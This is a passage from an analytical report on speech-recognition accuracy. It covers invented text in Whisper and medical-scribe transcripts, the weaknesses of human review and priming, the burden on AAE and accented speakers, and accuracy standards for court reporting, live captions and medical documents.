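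The measured rate depends on what counts as invented text. Zolkepli's figure for room noise is 61.9% if only words count and 100% if a lone full stop also counts. The kind of recording matters more. In 8,000 clips of each type, Zolkepli's search found invented text or runaway repetition in 0.01% of clean read speech, 2.94% of meetings recorded from a distance and 54.7% of unedited YouTube audio. A supplier who tests on clean recordings could therefore honestly report almost no such errors, while a police force whose cameras record long silences and street noise should expect far more. None of these tests repeats the 2023 design on the companies' newest services, so nobody can put a single number on the improvement.

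Training a model to invent less text can also make it miss real speech. One Malay version of Whisper, whose training included audio without speech, wrote words on 16.7% of the room-noise clips in Zolkepli's test, but it recovered only 41.1% of the phrases people spoke, compared with 69.8% for large-v3. Zolkepli also tried adding training recordings in which a voice says the phrases that Whisper tends to invent. The best version wrote words on 2.4% of the room-noise clips and recovered 82.7% of the spoken phrases. Buyers should ask for both figures, because a model that deletes a quiet witness's answer could still score well on invented text.

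Word error rate (WER) does not reliably reveal invented text, which Barański and colleagues found in transcripts with a WER as low as 6.25%. The inventions also tend to be short. On average, a model's ten most common inventions made up 55% of its total, and words such as "okay", "yeah" and "yes" recur across models. An invented "yes" during a silence would be harmless in an earnings call, but after a detective's question it would read as an answer. Automatic detectors can't yet replace human checking. The best one the researchers tried on Whisper large-v3 found 58.5% of the transcripts with inventions, and nearly half of the transcripts it flagged had none.

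### Invented content in medical notes

An ambient scribe adds a second step at which text can be invented, because software first transcribes the consultation and a language model then turns the transcript into a note. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* (2026) describes a mishearing and an invented recommendation at a Dutch-speaking clinic. The stomach drug pantoprazole became "plantenzorg", Dutch for plant care. After a patient described their history of cancer, another draft advised continuing chemotherapy, which the cardiologist had no reason to recommend.

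*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports on a pilot at the University of California, Davis, in July and August 2024. Physicians rated 356 draft notes from their own clinics. They found invented content in 11.5% of the drafts, and 5.3% contained an error that risked serious harm if nobody corrected it. One draft said that a patient had diabetes, and another told a patient to start aspirin for ankle pain.

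*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (2025) gives a rate that looks far lower, 1.47% of the 12,999 sentences that clinicians examined. The two figures are compatible. If inventions fell at random, a note of ten such sentences would have a 14% chance of containing at least one:

1 − (1 − 0.0147)¹⁰ ≈ 0.14

The clinicians judged 44% of the inventions significant enough to affect a patient's diagnosis or care. One of the paper's authors works for Tortus AI, a scribe company with an interest in the result. Later figures don't show whether scribes invent less than they did in 2024. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*, a June 2026 review, cites a study in which 70% of drafts had at least one error, but that figure includes every kind of error, not only inventions.

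### What a human check takes for granted

Institutions that adopt these tools usually promise that a person will check the output. The UK's courts service says any wider use of AI transcripts would need human review, according to a ministerial answer on Parallel Parliament's *Criminal Proceedings* page. *Regulating the drafting fiction*, an October 2026 analysis of official guidance on medical scribes, found that the documents treat clinician checking as the central safeguard but define it in different ways.

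To catch an error, the checker must have the audio, listen to it, notice that the transcript differs from it, and understand the speaker's dialect. If each of these conditions held 90% of the time, independently, the check would catch about two-thirds of the errors (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66).

People who check transcripts often don't have the audio. Without it, they can remove nonsense but can't recover what the speaker said. Canadian Lawyer's *His Majesty’s Courts & Tribunals Service to trial Justice Transcribe service* reports that the vice president of the Law Society of England and Wales, responding to a planned trial of AI transcription in the Crown courts, asked for the recordings to be kept so that people could verify the transcripts.

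Clinicians generally check notes from memory. Preston, Habli and colleagues (2026), in *The Myth of Effortless Clinical Documentation Automation*, point out that the note arrives after the consultation, when the clinician may have seen several similar patients. The physicians at Davis rated their drafts a median of 3.9 hours after the visit. They probably missed some invented text, so the 11.5% is more likely too low than too high. Someone who reads the note later, such as a pharmacist or a specialist, has neither the audio nor a memory of the visit.

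People don't necessarily use the material they have for checking. At Davis, physicians left 14.9% of 960 notes unedited. This doesn't prove carelessness, since physicians found no faults in 68% of the drafts they rated. But their editing habits differed widely. One changed an average of 1.9% of the words in a note and another changed 69.3%. Specialty accounts for some of this difference, but physicians probably didn't all check equally closely. Social workers in Britain also disagree about who is responsible for oversight, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's interviews with 39 of them across 17 councils (Eichler (2026), in *Call for stronger governance of AI transcription in social work*). Preston and colleagues add that employers buy scribes to save time, which puts pressure on clinicians to check quickly.

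Gefen (2026), in *Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record*, reports that a patient caught a false claim of drug use after it had reached a medical letter. Patients who never see their records, or can't read the language they are written in, can't catch such errors.

### Hearing what the page suggests

Even careful listeners can make mistakes, because reading a transcript changes what people hear, an effect researchers call priming. One example comes from a New Zealand murder case. In 1994 David Bain phoned emergency services to report that he had found his family dead, and a jury later convicted him of killing them. Before his 2009 retrial, a police officer thought he heard "I shot the prick" in four seconds of heavy breathing on the recording of the call. Phonetics experts on both sides agreed that he was wrong. The court cut the passage, and the new jury acquitted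 Bain.

Fraser and Kinoshita (2021), in *Injustice Arising from the Unnoticed Power of Priming*, played the call to 50 students, most of them from a forensic linguistics course, who could replay it as often as they liked. On first listening, with no suggestion, nobody heard the officer's phrase, "I shot the prick", and 38% heard no words at all. When told that some people heard that phrase, about half accepted it. The researchers also suggested "I can't breathe", which about a third had heard unprompted. 84% of the students who got this suggestion first accepted it, compared with 68% of those who had already seen the officer's phrase. Only one student heard "I can't breathe" at every stage.

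Students were asked only whether the caller "might have said" the phrase, so some may have been agreeing that it was possible. But nearly all of those who accepted the officer's phrase when it came first said they were confident. The recording is also an extreme case, since it may contain no words. Fraser (2018), in *‘Assisting’ listeners to hear words that aren’t there*, found a similar effect with an indistinct recording from another murder trial. A very high proportion of listeners heard a phrase the researcher had made up.

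These experiments are especially relevant to invented text because, when software writes a fluent sentence over breathing or background noise, the checker hears an unclear sound while reading a clear suggestion. Court procedure can make this worse. Australian judges tell jurors to use a police transcript only as an aid and to trust their own ears, and lawyers and judges check the transcript beforehand by listening to the recording themselves. Fraser and Kinoshita argue that neither safeguard works well, because someone primed by the transcript sincerely hears its words. Offering jurors two versions may not help either, since the officer's phrase made students less likely to accept the more plausible one.

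Priming can't explain every missed error, because checkers miss errors even when the recording is clear. Harrington and colleagues describe a 2026 pilot in which people reviewed machine transcripts of interviews with good audio. Fewer than half of the participants corrected the wrong place names and pronouns. Such errors can place a suspect in the wrong town or attribute an action to the wrong person.

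People also defer to a machine's suggestion in their own field. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Rating a scan is harder than comparing two sets of words, so the figures don't carry over directly, but they suggest that experience reduces the problem without removing it.

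*For the record*, a 2026 review of voice technology in dentistry and wider healthcare, cites contrary evidence that clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes fell from 63.6% to 7.8% after human review. Review is clearly worth doing, but a note that a clinician dictated is easier to check than a conversation, in which the other person's words matter and a wrong transcription may be just as plausible as the right one.

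Dialect makes errors harder to catch. The Philadelphia court reporters struggled with AAE even when transcribing from scratch. A checker who understood the dialect no better would start from a fluent but wrong draft and might easily approve it. The studies of checking described here did not compare checkers who know a dialect with those who don't, so the size of the effect is unknown.

### Checking the audio or checking a summary

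A county court in Ohio checks its AI-drafted transcripts thoroughly and certifies none of them straight from the software. Court News Ohio's *Technology Helps Court in Lawrence County Deliver Timely Transcripts* describes how the court reporter, Tina Riedel, runs the recording through AI software and then reads the draft while listening to all of the audio. She can isolate one microphone, slow down fast speech and replay a passage. She also attends every hearing. When the draft of a quick exchange between a lawyer and a witness is too messy, she deletes it and types that part herself.

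Riedel and the judge estimate that this halves her time. Transcribing by hand usually takes four to ten times the length of the recording, according to Harrington and colleagues, so an hour-long hearing would still take two to five hours of work, much longer than a quick read-through.

The method's weakness is that Riedel reads the draft as she listens, so it can prime her. Typing a passage afresh removes that influence, but she does this where the draft is visibly bad, and priming matters most where the draft reads well. A court could reduce this risk by having a second person, who knows the dialect and hasn't seen the draft, transcribe the passages that could decide a case. For indistinct recordings, Fraser and Kinoshita argue that even an expert can't make a police transcript reliable by reviewing it, and that trained transcribers should produce the first version.

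Checking only a summary is much weaker, because a summary drops most of the words that might have exposed a mistake, and a summarizer may turn a nonsensical phrase into a sensible one. Harrington and colleagues note that this may be the only checking done with the UK's Justice Transcribe, which had summarized more than 1.5 million meetings by September 2026, according to the Ministry of Justice's *AI Action Plan Explorer*.

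A summary can also be wrong when the transcript is right. *The Third Listener* (SmarterArticles, 2026) describes a test in which a clinician suggested a thumb splint and then chose a wrist brace instead. In its note, the scribe recorded the splint as applied. Someone with the transcript could have seen that the clinician had changed their mind.

*Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* (2026) tested two scribes on simulated consultations in which an interpreter made 20 mistakes. The scribes carried 11 and 12 of these into their notes, including 8 and 10 of the 10 that affected the patient's words. Clinicians are probably most likely to notice errors in their own advice, but they depend on the record for the patient's account. The sample is small, and the errors came from interpreters instead of recognition software, but a misheard word can reach a note in the same way.

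### How checking can widen a gap

Checking reduces everyone's errors, but a group that starts with more of them also ends with more. Two formulas describe the process:

errors left = words × WER × (1 − catch rate)

checking time = length of recording + errors corrected × time per correction

The catch rate is the share of errors that the checker finds and corrects. Suppose it is 70%, which is higher than the pilot found for names and pronouns but lower than in the best evidence from medical notes. Suppose also that an hour of speech contains 10,000 words and each correction takes five seconds. The error rates below are invented.

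| | First group | Second group | Second group, checker unfamiliar with the dialect |
|---|---|---|---|
| WER of the draft | 5% | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in the draft | 500 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Catch rate | 70% | 70% | 50% |
| Errors left | 150 | 300 | 500 |
| Checking time | 89 minutes | 118 minutes | 102 minutes |

With the same checker, the second group's transcripts take about half an hour longer to check and still contain twice as many errors. The checker would have to catch 85% of the errors to bring the number down to 150. The last column is more worrying because a checker who doesn't know the dialect notices fewer mistakes, and so finishes sooner but leaves more than three times as many errors as remain in the first group's transcripts. Judging checkers by speed would favor the one who misses more errors.

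Time limits widen the gap further. If the checker has 90 minutes for each hour of speech, they can finish the first group's recording but only about three-quarters of the second group's. The unchecked part keeps all its errors, so about 470 remain in total, even with the 70% catch rate in the checked part. An employer should therefore allow more time for worse drafts, which requires knowing each group's error rate beforehand.

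The errors that remain after checking are also harder to spot. Suppose that a quarter of the first group's 500 errors look and sound right, roughly the proportion among the substitutions in the British recordings. If the checker catches 40% of these and 80% of the others, the overall catch rate is still 70%, but 75 of the 150 remaining errors are plausible, which raises their share from a quarter to a half. A judge or doctor reading the corrected transcript is therefore less likely to notice any given error, though there are fewer of them.

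## What being misheard costs the speaker

Even when someone later corrects a transcript, the original mistakes may already have harmed the speaker, and WER does not measure that harm. Some people have to repeat themselves, fix the text or change how they talk until the software gets it right. Some readers of a faulty caption or transcript think less of the speaker. Some speakers stop using the service. One mistake can have all three effects, as when a person whose dictated message comes out wrong may have to retype it, may look careless to whoever received the first version, and may stop dictating.

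### Extra work

In *I don't Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive*, Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues (2021) asked 30 African American users of voice technology to keep a diary for two weeks. Participants described what they wanted each time they used an assistant or dictated a text, and how well it worked. They also made one-minute videos, recreated a bad experience on camera and completed an assigned task, such as emailing a colleague.

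All but two of the 30 said that they had changed the way they spoke to get better results. One tried to talk "real clear" and avoid slang. Others ended up doing the task by hand or proofreading every word. The title comes from a participant in Los Angeles who said that the devices didn't understand people's dialects. Having to change their speech bothered more participants than the errors themselves did:

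| Feeling | When errors occurred | When they had to change their speech |
|---|---|---|
| Frustrated | 77% | 53% |
| Bothered | 58% | 67% |
| Disappointed | 55% | 40% |
| Angry | 52% | 33% |

Most participants blamed the technology, but five blamed the way they spoke. Only six said that their race came to mind when errors occurred, so the study's figures don't support the researchers' claim in their discussion that African Americans attribute errors to their race rather than to the system. When asked whether they had to adapt because the technology didn't understand people of their racial group, fifteen of the 28 who answered agreed and nine disagreed.

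The 93% who changed their speech don't represent African Americans in general, because the researchers recruited only people who already believed that their way of speaking caused errors. The study also had no comparison group, and Mengesha and colleagues accept that a problem such as calling the wrong contact may be just as common for everyone. A 2023 study by Wenzel and colleagues, which *Lost in Transcription* cites, found that after recognition errors, Black speakers felt more self-conscious and had lower self-esteem than white speakers.

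Liang and Wassink (2026), in *This Wasn't Made for Me*, surveyed a larger and more varied group of 215 regular voice technology users between July 2023 and August 2025. Participants were mainly Black speakers in Atlanta, Black and French Creole speakers on the Gulf Coast, Hispanic and Black Caribbean speakers in Miami Beach, and Native American speakers in Tucson. The table shows what they did when the technology failed. Atlanta participants answered an earlier version of the questionnaire that lacked some of the options.

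| Response to failure | Atlanta (86 people) | Gulf Coast (61) | Miami Beach (43) | Tucson (25) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated themselves | 87% | 75% | 84% | 84% |
| Slowed down | – | 69% | 72% | 76% |
| Spoke louder | – | 59% | 84% | 88% |
| Did the task by hand | – | 59% | 77% | 80% |
| Asked someone else to do it | 10% | 21% | 37% | 36% |
| Stopped using the technology | 48% | 36% | 56% | 80% |

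In Atlanta, 58% of participants chose a broader option that covered changing their speech or switching dialect. A Gulf Coast participant described putting on a "white voice" for Siri, Apple's assistant. Many participants knew that developers hadn't built the systems with them in mind, yet still felt at fault. One in Tucson always wondered "what am I doing wrong", and one in Atlanta said, "I feel inadequate speaking my own first language".

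This study also lacks a comparison group. Speakers of standard English repeat themselves to their phones too, so the figures show that the work is common in these communities but not how much more of it they do. The researchers recruited through community centers, universities and personal contacts, and did not statistically test the differences they report between sites.

A simple model shows how a gap in accuracy becomes a gap in work. If the software gets a command right with probability p each time, a speaker needs on average

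attempts per command = 1 / p

If p is 95% for one group and 75% for another, the first group needs about 5 repeats per hundred commands and the second about 33. The second group's failure rate is five times as high, but its speakers have to repeat themselves more than six times as often. The real difference could be larger, because the formula assumes that attempts are independent, and a system that mishears a name once will often mishear it again.

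The effort of making oneself understood matters more when the information is important. *It’s Kind of Like Code-Switching*, a 2022 study, found that Black older adults had to adjust how they spoke to get health information from Google's home assistant. Carnegie Mellon University's *Researchers seek to reduce harm to multicultural users of voice assistants* quotes a user whose assistant failed to understand them when they didn't know where they were going. The user called the experience "very dangerous and confusing".

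Adapting can also make the software look more accurate than it is. If AAE speakers use less dialect with a device, their recorded voice commands will contain less of it than their conversations do. Meta's Fair-Speech dataset consists of such commands, so tests on it may understate the errors when the same people talk to a doctor or a detective.

### Giving up

About half of Liang and Wassink's participants said they stopped using the technology when it failed. The researchers describe this as complete discontinuation, but the answer appears in a list of ways to cope with a failure, and all the participants regularly used voice technology. Some probably meant that they gave up on one task or product. People who had abandoned voice technology altogether were unlikely to qualify for the study, so it can't show how many there are.

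The Tucson figure of 80% is the most striking, but it represents 20 of 25 people. Native American speakers there also reported more problems in every category than participants at any other site. Gulf Coast participants quit least and, according to the researchers, expressed the most self-blame. People who blame themselves for a failure may be less likely to quit, so a low quitting rate isn't good evidence that a service works well for a group.

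When people quit, they drop out of the statistics. Suppose a service has 80 users with a WER of 5% and 20 with a WER of 25%, who all speak equally often. The average WER is 9%. If half of the second group leaves, the average falls to 7.2%, although the software hasn't changed. A company that measures accuracy only on its current users could report this as progress. Counting departures by speaker group would show that the average fell because users left.

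People who are misheard can't always stop using speech recognition. A phone owner can type instead, but a witness can't withdraw from the court record, and a patient may not know that software is writing the note. Witnesses and patients are harmed by errors in those records.

Many participants still wanted the technology to improve. Three-quarters would give voice samples to help, and 63% would pay for a service that understood their dialect. Liang and Wassink argue that companies should pay for such samples and give the communities a say in their use. One Atlanta participant who was willing to help also said the work deserved compensation.

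### Judged by the subtitles

The preregistered experiment in *Lost in Transcription* tested whether viewers hold subtitle errors against the speaker. The researchers took one-minute clips from four talks in India by South Asian men who described starting a business. They used the AI voice generator ElevenLabs to replace each man's voice with one that had either an Indian or an American accent, so the same face, gestures and words could come with either.

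One of the researchers wrote accurate subtitles. For the faulty ones, the researchers used output from Google Meet, the least accurate of the seven products they had compared. They ran both voices of each clip through it and kept the transcript with more errors. The four they kept had an average word error rate of 32%. In one, "So I left my corporate job" became "So I met my pocket job".

The 207 viewers, all in the United States, each watched two clips with the same accent, one with accurate subtitles and one with faulty ones. They then rated on a five-point scale how clearly the speaker pronounced words, how knowledgeable the speaker seemed, how clear the main points were, and how genuine the message felt.

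| Average rating (1 to 5) | Accurate subtitles | Faulty subtitles |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker, Indian accent | 3.98 | 3.48 |
| Speaker, American accent | 3.88 | 3.43 |
| Content, Indian accent | 4.21 | 3.87 |
| Content, American accent | 4.26 | 3.80 |

In the researchers' statistical model, accurate subtitles raised the speaker's rating by 0.45 points and the content's by 0.34, and both effects were statistically significant. Even though viewers could hear the talk, they rated a speaker's pronunciation and knowledge lower because of mistakes the speaker hadn't made. The penalty could be larger when a manager or judge has only the text, since they have less reason to suspect the software, but the experiment didn't test this.

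Accent made no significant difference to the ratings or to the effect of the errors, but this is weak evidence that accent doesn't matter. The estimated effect of errors on speaker ratings was almost the same for both accents, but the margin of error on the difference was about a quarter of a point either way, so the penalty could have been 50% larger for one accent than for the other. The researchers say that showing each viewer only one accent reduced their power to detect such differences. They also tested only one demographic group, South Asian men, and didn't ask viewers whether they blamed the speaker or the software.

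The accents were also hard to tell apart. In a pre-test, viewers rated the "American" voices 27 on average and the Indian ones 18, on a scale from 0 (not American) to 100 (American). Google Meet's error rate was about 31% for both. The experiment therefore can't show how viewers would treat a speaker with a plainly American accent and one with a strong Indian accent.

The researchers still expect accented speakers to suffer more, because software makes more errors on their speech. That follows if ratings fall steadily as errors increase, but the experiment compared only accurate subtitles with very bad ones. It doesn't show whether a speaker with a word error rate of 15% would be rated lower than one with a rate of 5%.

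Kim and colleagues (2024) had earlier found that subtitle errors did not affect how people saw the speaker or the content. Their study used different speakers for the native and non-native accents, so differences in appearance and delivery may have hidden the effect. The newer study controls for these differences, which makes its main result more convincing, but a single experiment on four clips isn't conclusive.

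Some companies transcribe job candidates' recorded interview answers and score them on clarity, keywords or sentiment, according to Axios' *AI can't hear everyone equally* (2025). A 2024 study by Hickman and colleagues, cited in *Lost in Transcription*, found more transcription errors in such interviews for speakers with non-standard accents. A candidate whose keywords are transcribed incorrectly could get a lower score and then look less competent to the manager who reads the transcript.

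### The same script, a lower score

Some newer models process the recording itself rather than a transcript, so they can react to a voice as well as to the words. *Accent bias* (Schlosser, 2026), an article on the technology site GeekWire, reports on a University of Washington study of how such models score interviews and tests. Models from Google and OpenAI gave American and British speakers higher scores than Chinese and Nigerian speakers, even when everyone read the same script.

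The fixed script rules out differences in what people chose to say, but a model could still mark down the accent itself or mishear some of the words. To tell which, a tester can give the same model the written script and the audio and check whether it also transcribes the audio correctly. Fairness also depends on the task. Pronunciation may be part of what a spoken English test measures, but it shouldn't affect the score for an interview answer about managing a budget.

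*The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) found that speech models gave less helpful answers to some accents than to others. Three models received the same questions in six accents, and another AI model compared the answers across accents. Answers to the Eastern European accent won only 31.6% of their comparisons and lost overall to those for every other accent. The answers were almost equally polite, with 88% of comparisons on respectfulness ending in ties, so a user would be unlikely to notice anything wrong. On a five-point scale for helpfulness, the gap between the accents with the highest and lowest scores was 0.59 points for LFM2-Audio and 0.14 for Qwen3-Omni.

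*VIBE* (2026) tested twelve models on real recordings of accented speech. In a check with 24 speakers from a second collection, accent affected the models' answers least when they reviewed job candidates (1.97 on the study's scale) and most when they gave advice (8.25). This gives some reason for caution in drawing conclusions about hiring, but it doesn't contradict the Washington result, since the models and tasks differ and the smallest effect isn't zero. An employer can't infer a product's bias from a study of another model and has to test the one it plans to use.

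### What a better transcript would fix

More accurate recognition for the groups who now do the extra work would remove most of that work. It would also remove a reason to quit, but wouldn't necessarily bring back people who have already quit. Liang and Wassink cite a 2022 study in which about 76% of people who found the effort and concerns of voice assistants excessive said they would never return. Self-blame can be reduced sooner. Wenzel and Kaufman, the researchers in the Carnegie Mellon University article, suggest that an assistant should explain what went wrong without blaming the user.

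Accurate captions would prevent the rating penalty in the subtitle experiment, but only if viewers see them while they watch. Correcting the transcript a week later doesn't help a candidate a manager has already rejected.

Some bias would remain even with a perfect transcript, because people often discount what accented speakers say. *Why the voice behind the message changes how we perceive it* (ASU News, Arizona State University, 2026) recommends good subtitles, which make accented speech easier to follow, but describes awareness of the bias as the most important remedy.

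An accurate transcript could also let an employer use automated scoring on the text alone, so that the model never receives the voice. The text would still show the speaker's grammar, and a model or manager could mark the answer down by treating "he working" as a mistake. Rewriting the answer in standard English would avoid this but change the speaker's words and possibly their meaning. Mengesha and colleagues recommend asking AAE speakers how they want software to write down their speech, and an employer could offer candidates that choice before the interview.

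## Accuracy standards in use and under test

Courts, broadcasters and medical transcription services have accuracy requirements, most of which they wrote for human transcribers. Some now use the same figures as targets for software. The figures range from 95% to 99.5%, but they are based on counting different things, and none includes a separate minimum for any speaker group.

### Certificates for court reporters

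The National Court Reporters Association (NCRA), a trade body, awards the best-known American certificate, the Registered Professional Reporter. According to NCRA's *Registered Professional Reporter (RPR)*, candidates take down three five-minute dictations in shorthand, then have 75 minutes to turn their notes into a transcript. They need 95% accuracy on each dictation. The last column below assumes that every wrong word counts as one error.

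| Dictation | Words per minute | Words in total | Errors allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary text | 180 | 900 | 45 |
| Judge's instructions to a jury | 200 | 1,000 | 50 |
| Questions and answers, as in testimony | 225 | 1,125 | 56 |

Texas Courts' *Court Reporters Certification* shows that Texas runs its own exam with the same three kinds of dictation, speeds and pass mark. Many other states accept the NCRA certificate in place of their own exam, so 95% is close to a national norm. Specialist certificates require somewhat more. NCRA's *Certified Realtime Reporter (CRR)*, for reporters whose text appears live, requires 96% at 200 words a minute. NVRA, a rival body for reporters who repeat testimony into a speech recognizer, lists pass marks from 95% to 97.5% in its *Facts & Figures*, with the highest for a captioning test that lasts 22.5 minutes.

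Each of these marks is a plain percentage, so a candidate who writes "did" for "didn't" loses no more than one who writes "a" for "the". Two of the three main dictations are prepared text, and the third is someone reading questions and answers at a steady speed. The published descriptions include no requirement about accent or dialect. A reporter can therefore hold a 95% certificate and still get 17% of words wrong in AAE sentences, as the Philadelphia reporters did on average.

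NCRA holds software to a stricter standard than the reporters it certifies. Its *Emerging Ethical and Legal Issues Related to the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) cites the 2020 audit of five speech recognition services and concludes that automated transcription "has no place" in a justice system dedicated to equality. The paper seems to have swapped the audit's figures for Black and white women. NCRA's members compete with the software. That doesn't make the argument wrong, but the same argument applies to a certificate that never tests reporters on AAE. NCRA could fix this fairly easily by adding a fourth dictation recorded by AAE speakers, since candidates already have to pass each dictation separately.

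### Transcripts of Crown Court trials

The Crown Court tries serious criminal cases in England and Wales, and private companies type its transcripts from recordings. Sarah Sackman, the courts minister, told Parliament in May 2025 that the transcription contract requires 99.5% accuracy and that the government was aiming for a similar level from AI (Parallel Parliament, *Law Reporting*, 2025). Her predecessor had given the same figure sixteen months earlier and said that software could not yet reach it reliably without human help (Parallel Parliament, *Law Reporting*, 2024).

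If the figure refers to words, it allows one error in every 200, a tenth of the rate the American certificate allows. The two limits aren't directly comparable, because British transcribers can replay the recording and ask the court for case papers to check a name, while an American candidate hears the dictation once. Neither minister defined an error or said whether a wrong comma counts as much as a missing "not".

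The Lord Chancellor's *Framework Agreement for the Provision of Court Reporting and Transcription Services* (2023), which runs until June 2027, requires verbatim transcripts, with one exception. When a judge giving a ruling breaks off a sentence and starts it again, the transcriber keeps only the second attempt. The exception does not cover witnesses, so a witness's "they was" should stay in the record.

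Suppliers do most of the checking. They review a sample of their transcripts, at a rate they agree with the ministry, and certify every transcript as accurate and complete. If someone disputes a transcript's accuracy, the ministry's decision is final. Suppliers also report monthly on transcripts that failed the quality criteria, categorised by type of court, type of audio and who ordered the transcript. The reports have no category for the speaker, so the ministry can't tell from them whether transcripts of witnesses with, say, Jamaican or Glaswegian accents fail more often.

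An overall figure of 99.5% could hide a large gap. Suppose that speakers of one dialect account for 5% of the words in a supplier's transcripts, and that the supplier gets 5% of those words wrong. This uses up half of the permitted errors:

0.05 × 5% = 0.25%

The supplier can still meet the contract if its error rate for other speakers is about 0.26%. The system would then make nineteen times as many errors per word for speakers of the dialect.

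The contract requires suppliers to provide bilingual transcripts and Welsh-speaking staff to comply with Welsh-language legislation. The skills it lists for transcribers include legal terminology and the accurate spelling of names, but not familiarity with any accent or dialect of English.

It is also unclear how closely suppliers' own measurements follow the 99.5% figure. Acolad, an authorized contractor, advertises a "99% accuracy rate" for its court work in *MOJ-Authorised Transcription Provider*, which would mean twice the permitted number of errors. The company may have rounded the figure or measured something else.

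High accuracy is expensive, and the person who wants the transcript usually pays. Suppliers charge for every 72 words. Parallel Parliament's *Court and Tribunal Transcripts Debate* (2026) reproduces a March 2026 debate in which Robbie Moore, a Conservative MP, described quotes of up to £50,000, and a woman who would have had to pay more than £30,000 for the transcript of a seven-week trial in which she was the complainant. Jake Richards replied for the government that it was "paramount that court transcripts are perfect". The 99.5% standard falls short of perfection, and a transcript is no use to a victim who can't afford it. The case for cheaper AI transcripts is therefore strong even if they are slightly less accurate, but it is weaker if the additional errors fall mainly on a few groups of speakers.

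### Weighted errors in live captions

Live captions need a different test, because captioners deliberately shorten what people say to keep up with them. The subtitling researchers Pablo Romero-Fresco and Juan Martínez designed the NER model for this purpose. A scorer compares the captions with the speech and sorts the errors into two kinds. Edition errors (E) come from the captioner's editing, such as leaving out information. Recognition errors (R) are wrong words, usually caused by the software. Edits that keep the meaning don't count as errors.

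NER score = (N − E − R) / N × 100

N is the number of words in the captions, counting each punctuation mark as a word. A minor error, which viewers can easily ignore, counts as 0.25. A standard error, which loses information or produces nonsense, counts as 0.5. A serious error, which gives viewers believable but false information, counts as 1. Captions need a score of at least 98% to be acceptable.

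In 2019, Canada's broadcasting regulator, the CRTC, required live English-language captions to reach 98% accuracy, measured with its own version of the model. Ofcom, the UK regulator, used the model between 2013 and 2015 to score samples of live subtitles. Both regulators sampled actual broadcasts, which are a more realistic test than dictation.

In an invented example, a councillor says this at a televised meeting:

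"Um, so the, the council will not close the clinic on Mill Road, you know, until the new one is open, and I want to be really clear about that, because people have been very worried."

The passage has 36 words. Three captioning services produce three versions:

- Tidied: "The council will not close the clinic on Mill Road until the new one is open. I want to be clear about that because people have been worried."
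- Near-verbatim: every word is right except that "not" has become "now".
- Shortened: the tidied version without "on Mill Road", and with "been" spelled "bean".

| Caption | WER | Cost of errors | NER score | Result at 98% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tidied | 8/36 = 22% | 0 | 30/30 = 100% | Pass |
| Near-verbatim | 1/36 = 3% | 1 | 42/43 = 97.7% | Fail |
| Shortened | 12/36 = 33% | 0.75 | 26.25/27 = 97.2% | Fail |

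WER ranks the near-verbatim caption far ahead of the others, even though viewers would read in it that the council will now close the clinic. The NER score ranks the tidied caption first, which is a better ranking for anyone who depends on the captions.

The result for the shortened caption depends on the scorer's judgment. The calculation counts the missing location as a standard error. If the scorer considered it minor, the total deduction would fall to 0.5 and the caption would pass with a score of 26.5/27, or 98.1%.

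Under the model, good captions can also offset a dangerous error nearby. If the next 43 words and punctuation marks after the near-verbatim caption are perfect, the combined score is 85/86, or 98.8%, which is a pass. A 98% score allows one serious error for every fifty words, which may be tolerable for a chat show but would be disastrous in a police interview.

Weighting errors by severity can make errors in transcribing dialect harder to detect. Suppose a guest says "He be working" and the caption reads "He's working". WER counts the change, though crudely. Under a weighted system, a scorer who doesn't know AAE may treat it as a harmless grammar correction and deduct nothing, even though it changes the meaning. Because the formula produces one score for the whole sample, this could happen to every AAE speaker on a program without being visible in the result.

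### Medical documents that fail on one error

The Association for Healthcare Documentation Integrity, the American professional body for people who transcribe doctors' dictation, separates critical errors from all others in its quality guidance. Critical errors are those that could endanger a patient or change their treatment, such as the wrong drug or dose. A single one is enough to fail a document, however accurate the rest is.

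The table compares what each rule permits in an hour of speech, or about 10,000 words.

| Rule | Errors allowed |
|---|---|
| 95% (American court reporters) | 500 of any kind |
| 99.5% (Crown Court suppliers) | 50 of any kind |
| 98% NER (Canadian live captions) | 200 serious, or 800 minor |
| One critical error fails (medical documents) | No critical errors |

The medical rule is the only one of the four under which many correct words can't make up for a dangerous mistake. It can also expose a gap between speakers. Suppose, with invented rates, that transcripts contain one critical error per 5,000 words for one group of doctors and three for another, and that the errors occur at random. About 10% of 500-word documents would fail for the first group and 26% for the second. A manager who sorted the failures by doctor would quickly see the difference. But the rule works only if the reviewer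 listens to the dictation and notices the mistake, and it covers one professional speaking carefully into a microphone, while an ambient scribe also has to transcribe the patient's speech.

### The Justice Transcribe study

In April 2026 the UK Ministry of Justice's *AI court transcripts to boost access to justice for victims* announced that the courts service would study whether Justice Transcribe, government software that probation officers already use, could meet the court accuracy standard while cutting time and cost. The Law Gazette reports that the study will use Crown Court proceedings and that victims could get free transcripts if it succeeds.

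The courts service is not known to have published any results. According to Westminster Brief, a minister told MPs in June that the government would go as far as it could on free transcripts while preserving their accuracy, but she gave no figures.

Earlier results from the ministry's transcription projects were also vague. In early 2025, the courts service finished testing AI transcription in the Immigration and Asylum Chamber, a tribunal that hears appeals. Solicitor News' *AI-Generated Transcripts Piloted in Criminal Proceedings as Government Acknowledges Error Risks* reports that the department found "strong accuracy" but gives no number. Many people who appear before the tribunal speak English as a second language, so results by first language would be especially useful. The Law Gazette says the purpose was to assist judges. If the software mostly transcribed judges, even an excellent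 score would be little evidence of how accurately it transcribes the people appealing.

The ministry regularly publishes data on Justice Transcribe's use in probation, but Harrington and colleagues note that the data cover only the number of meetings and an estimate of the time saved. As of March 2026, the ministry had published no estimate of time savings for court hearings, according to Parallel Parliament's *HM Courts and Tribunals Service* (2026).

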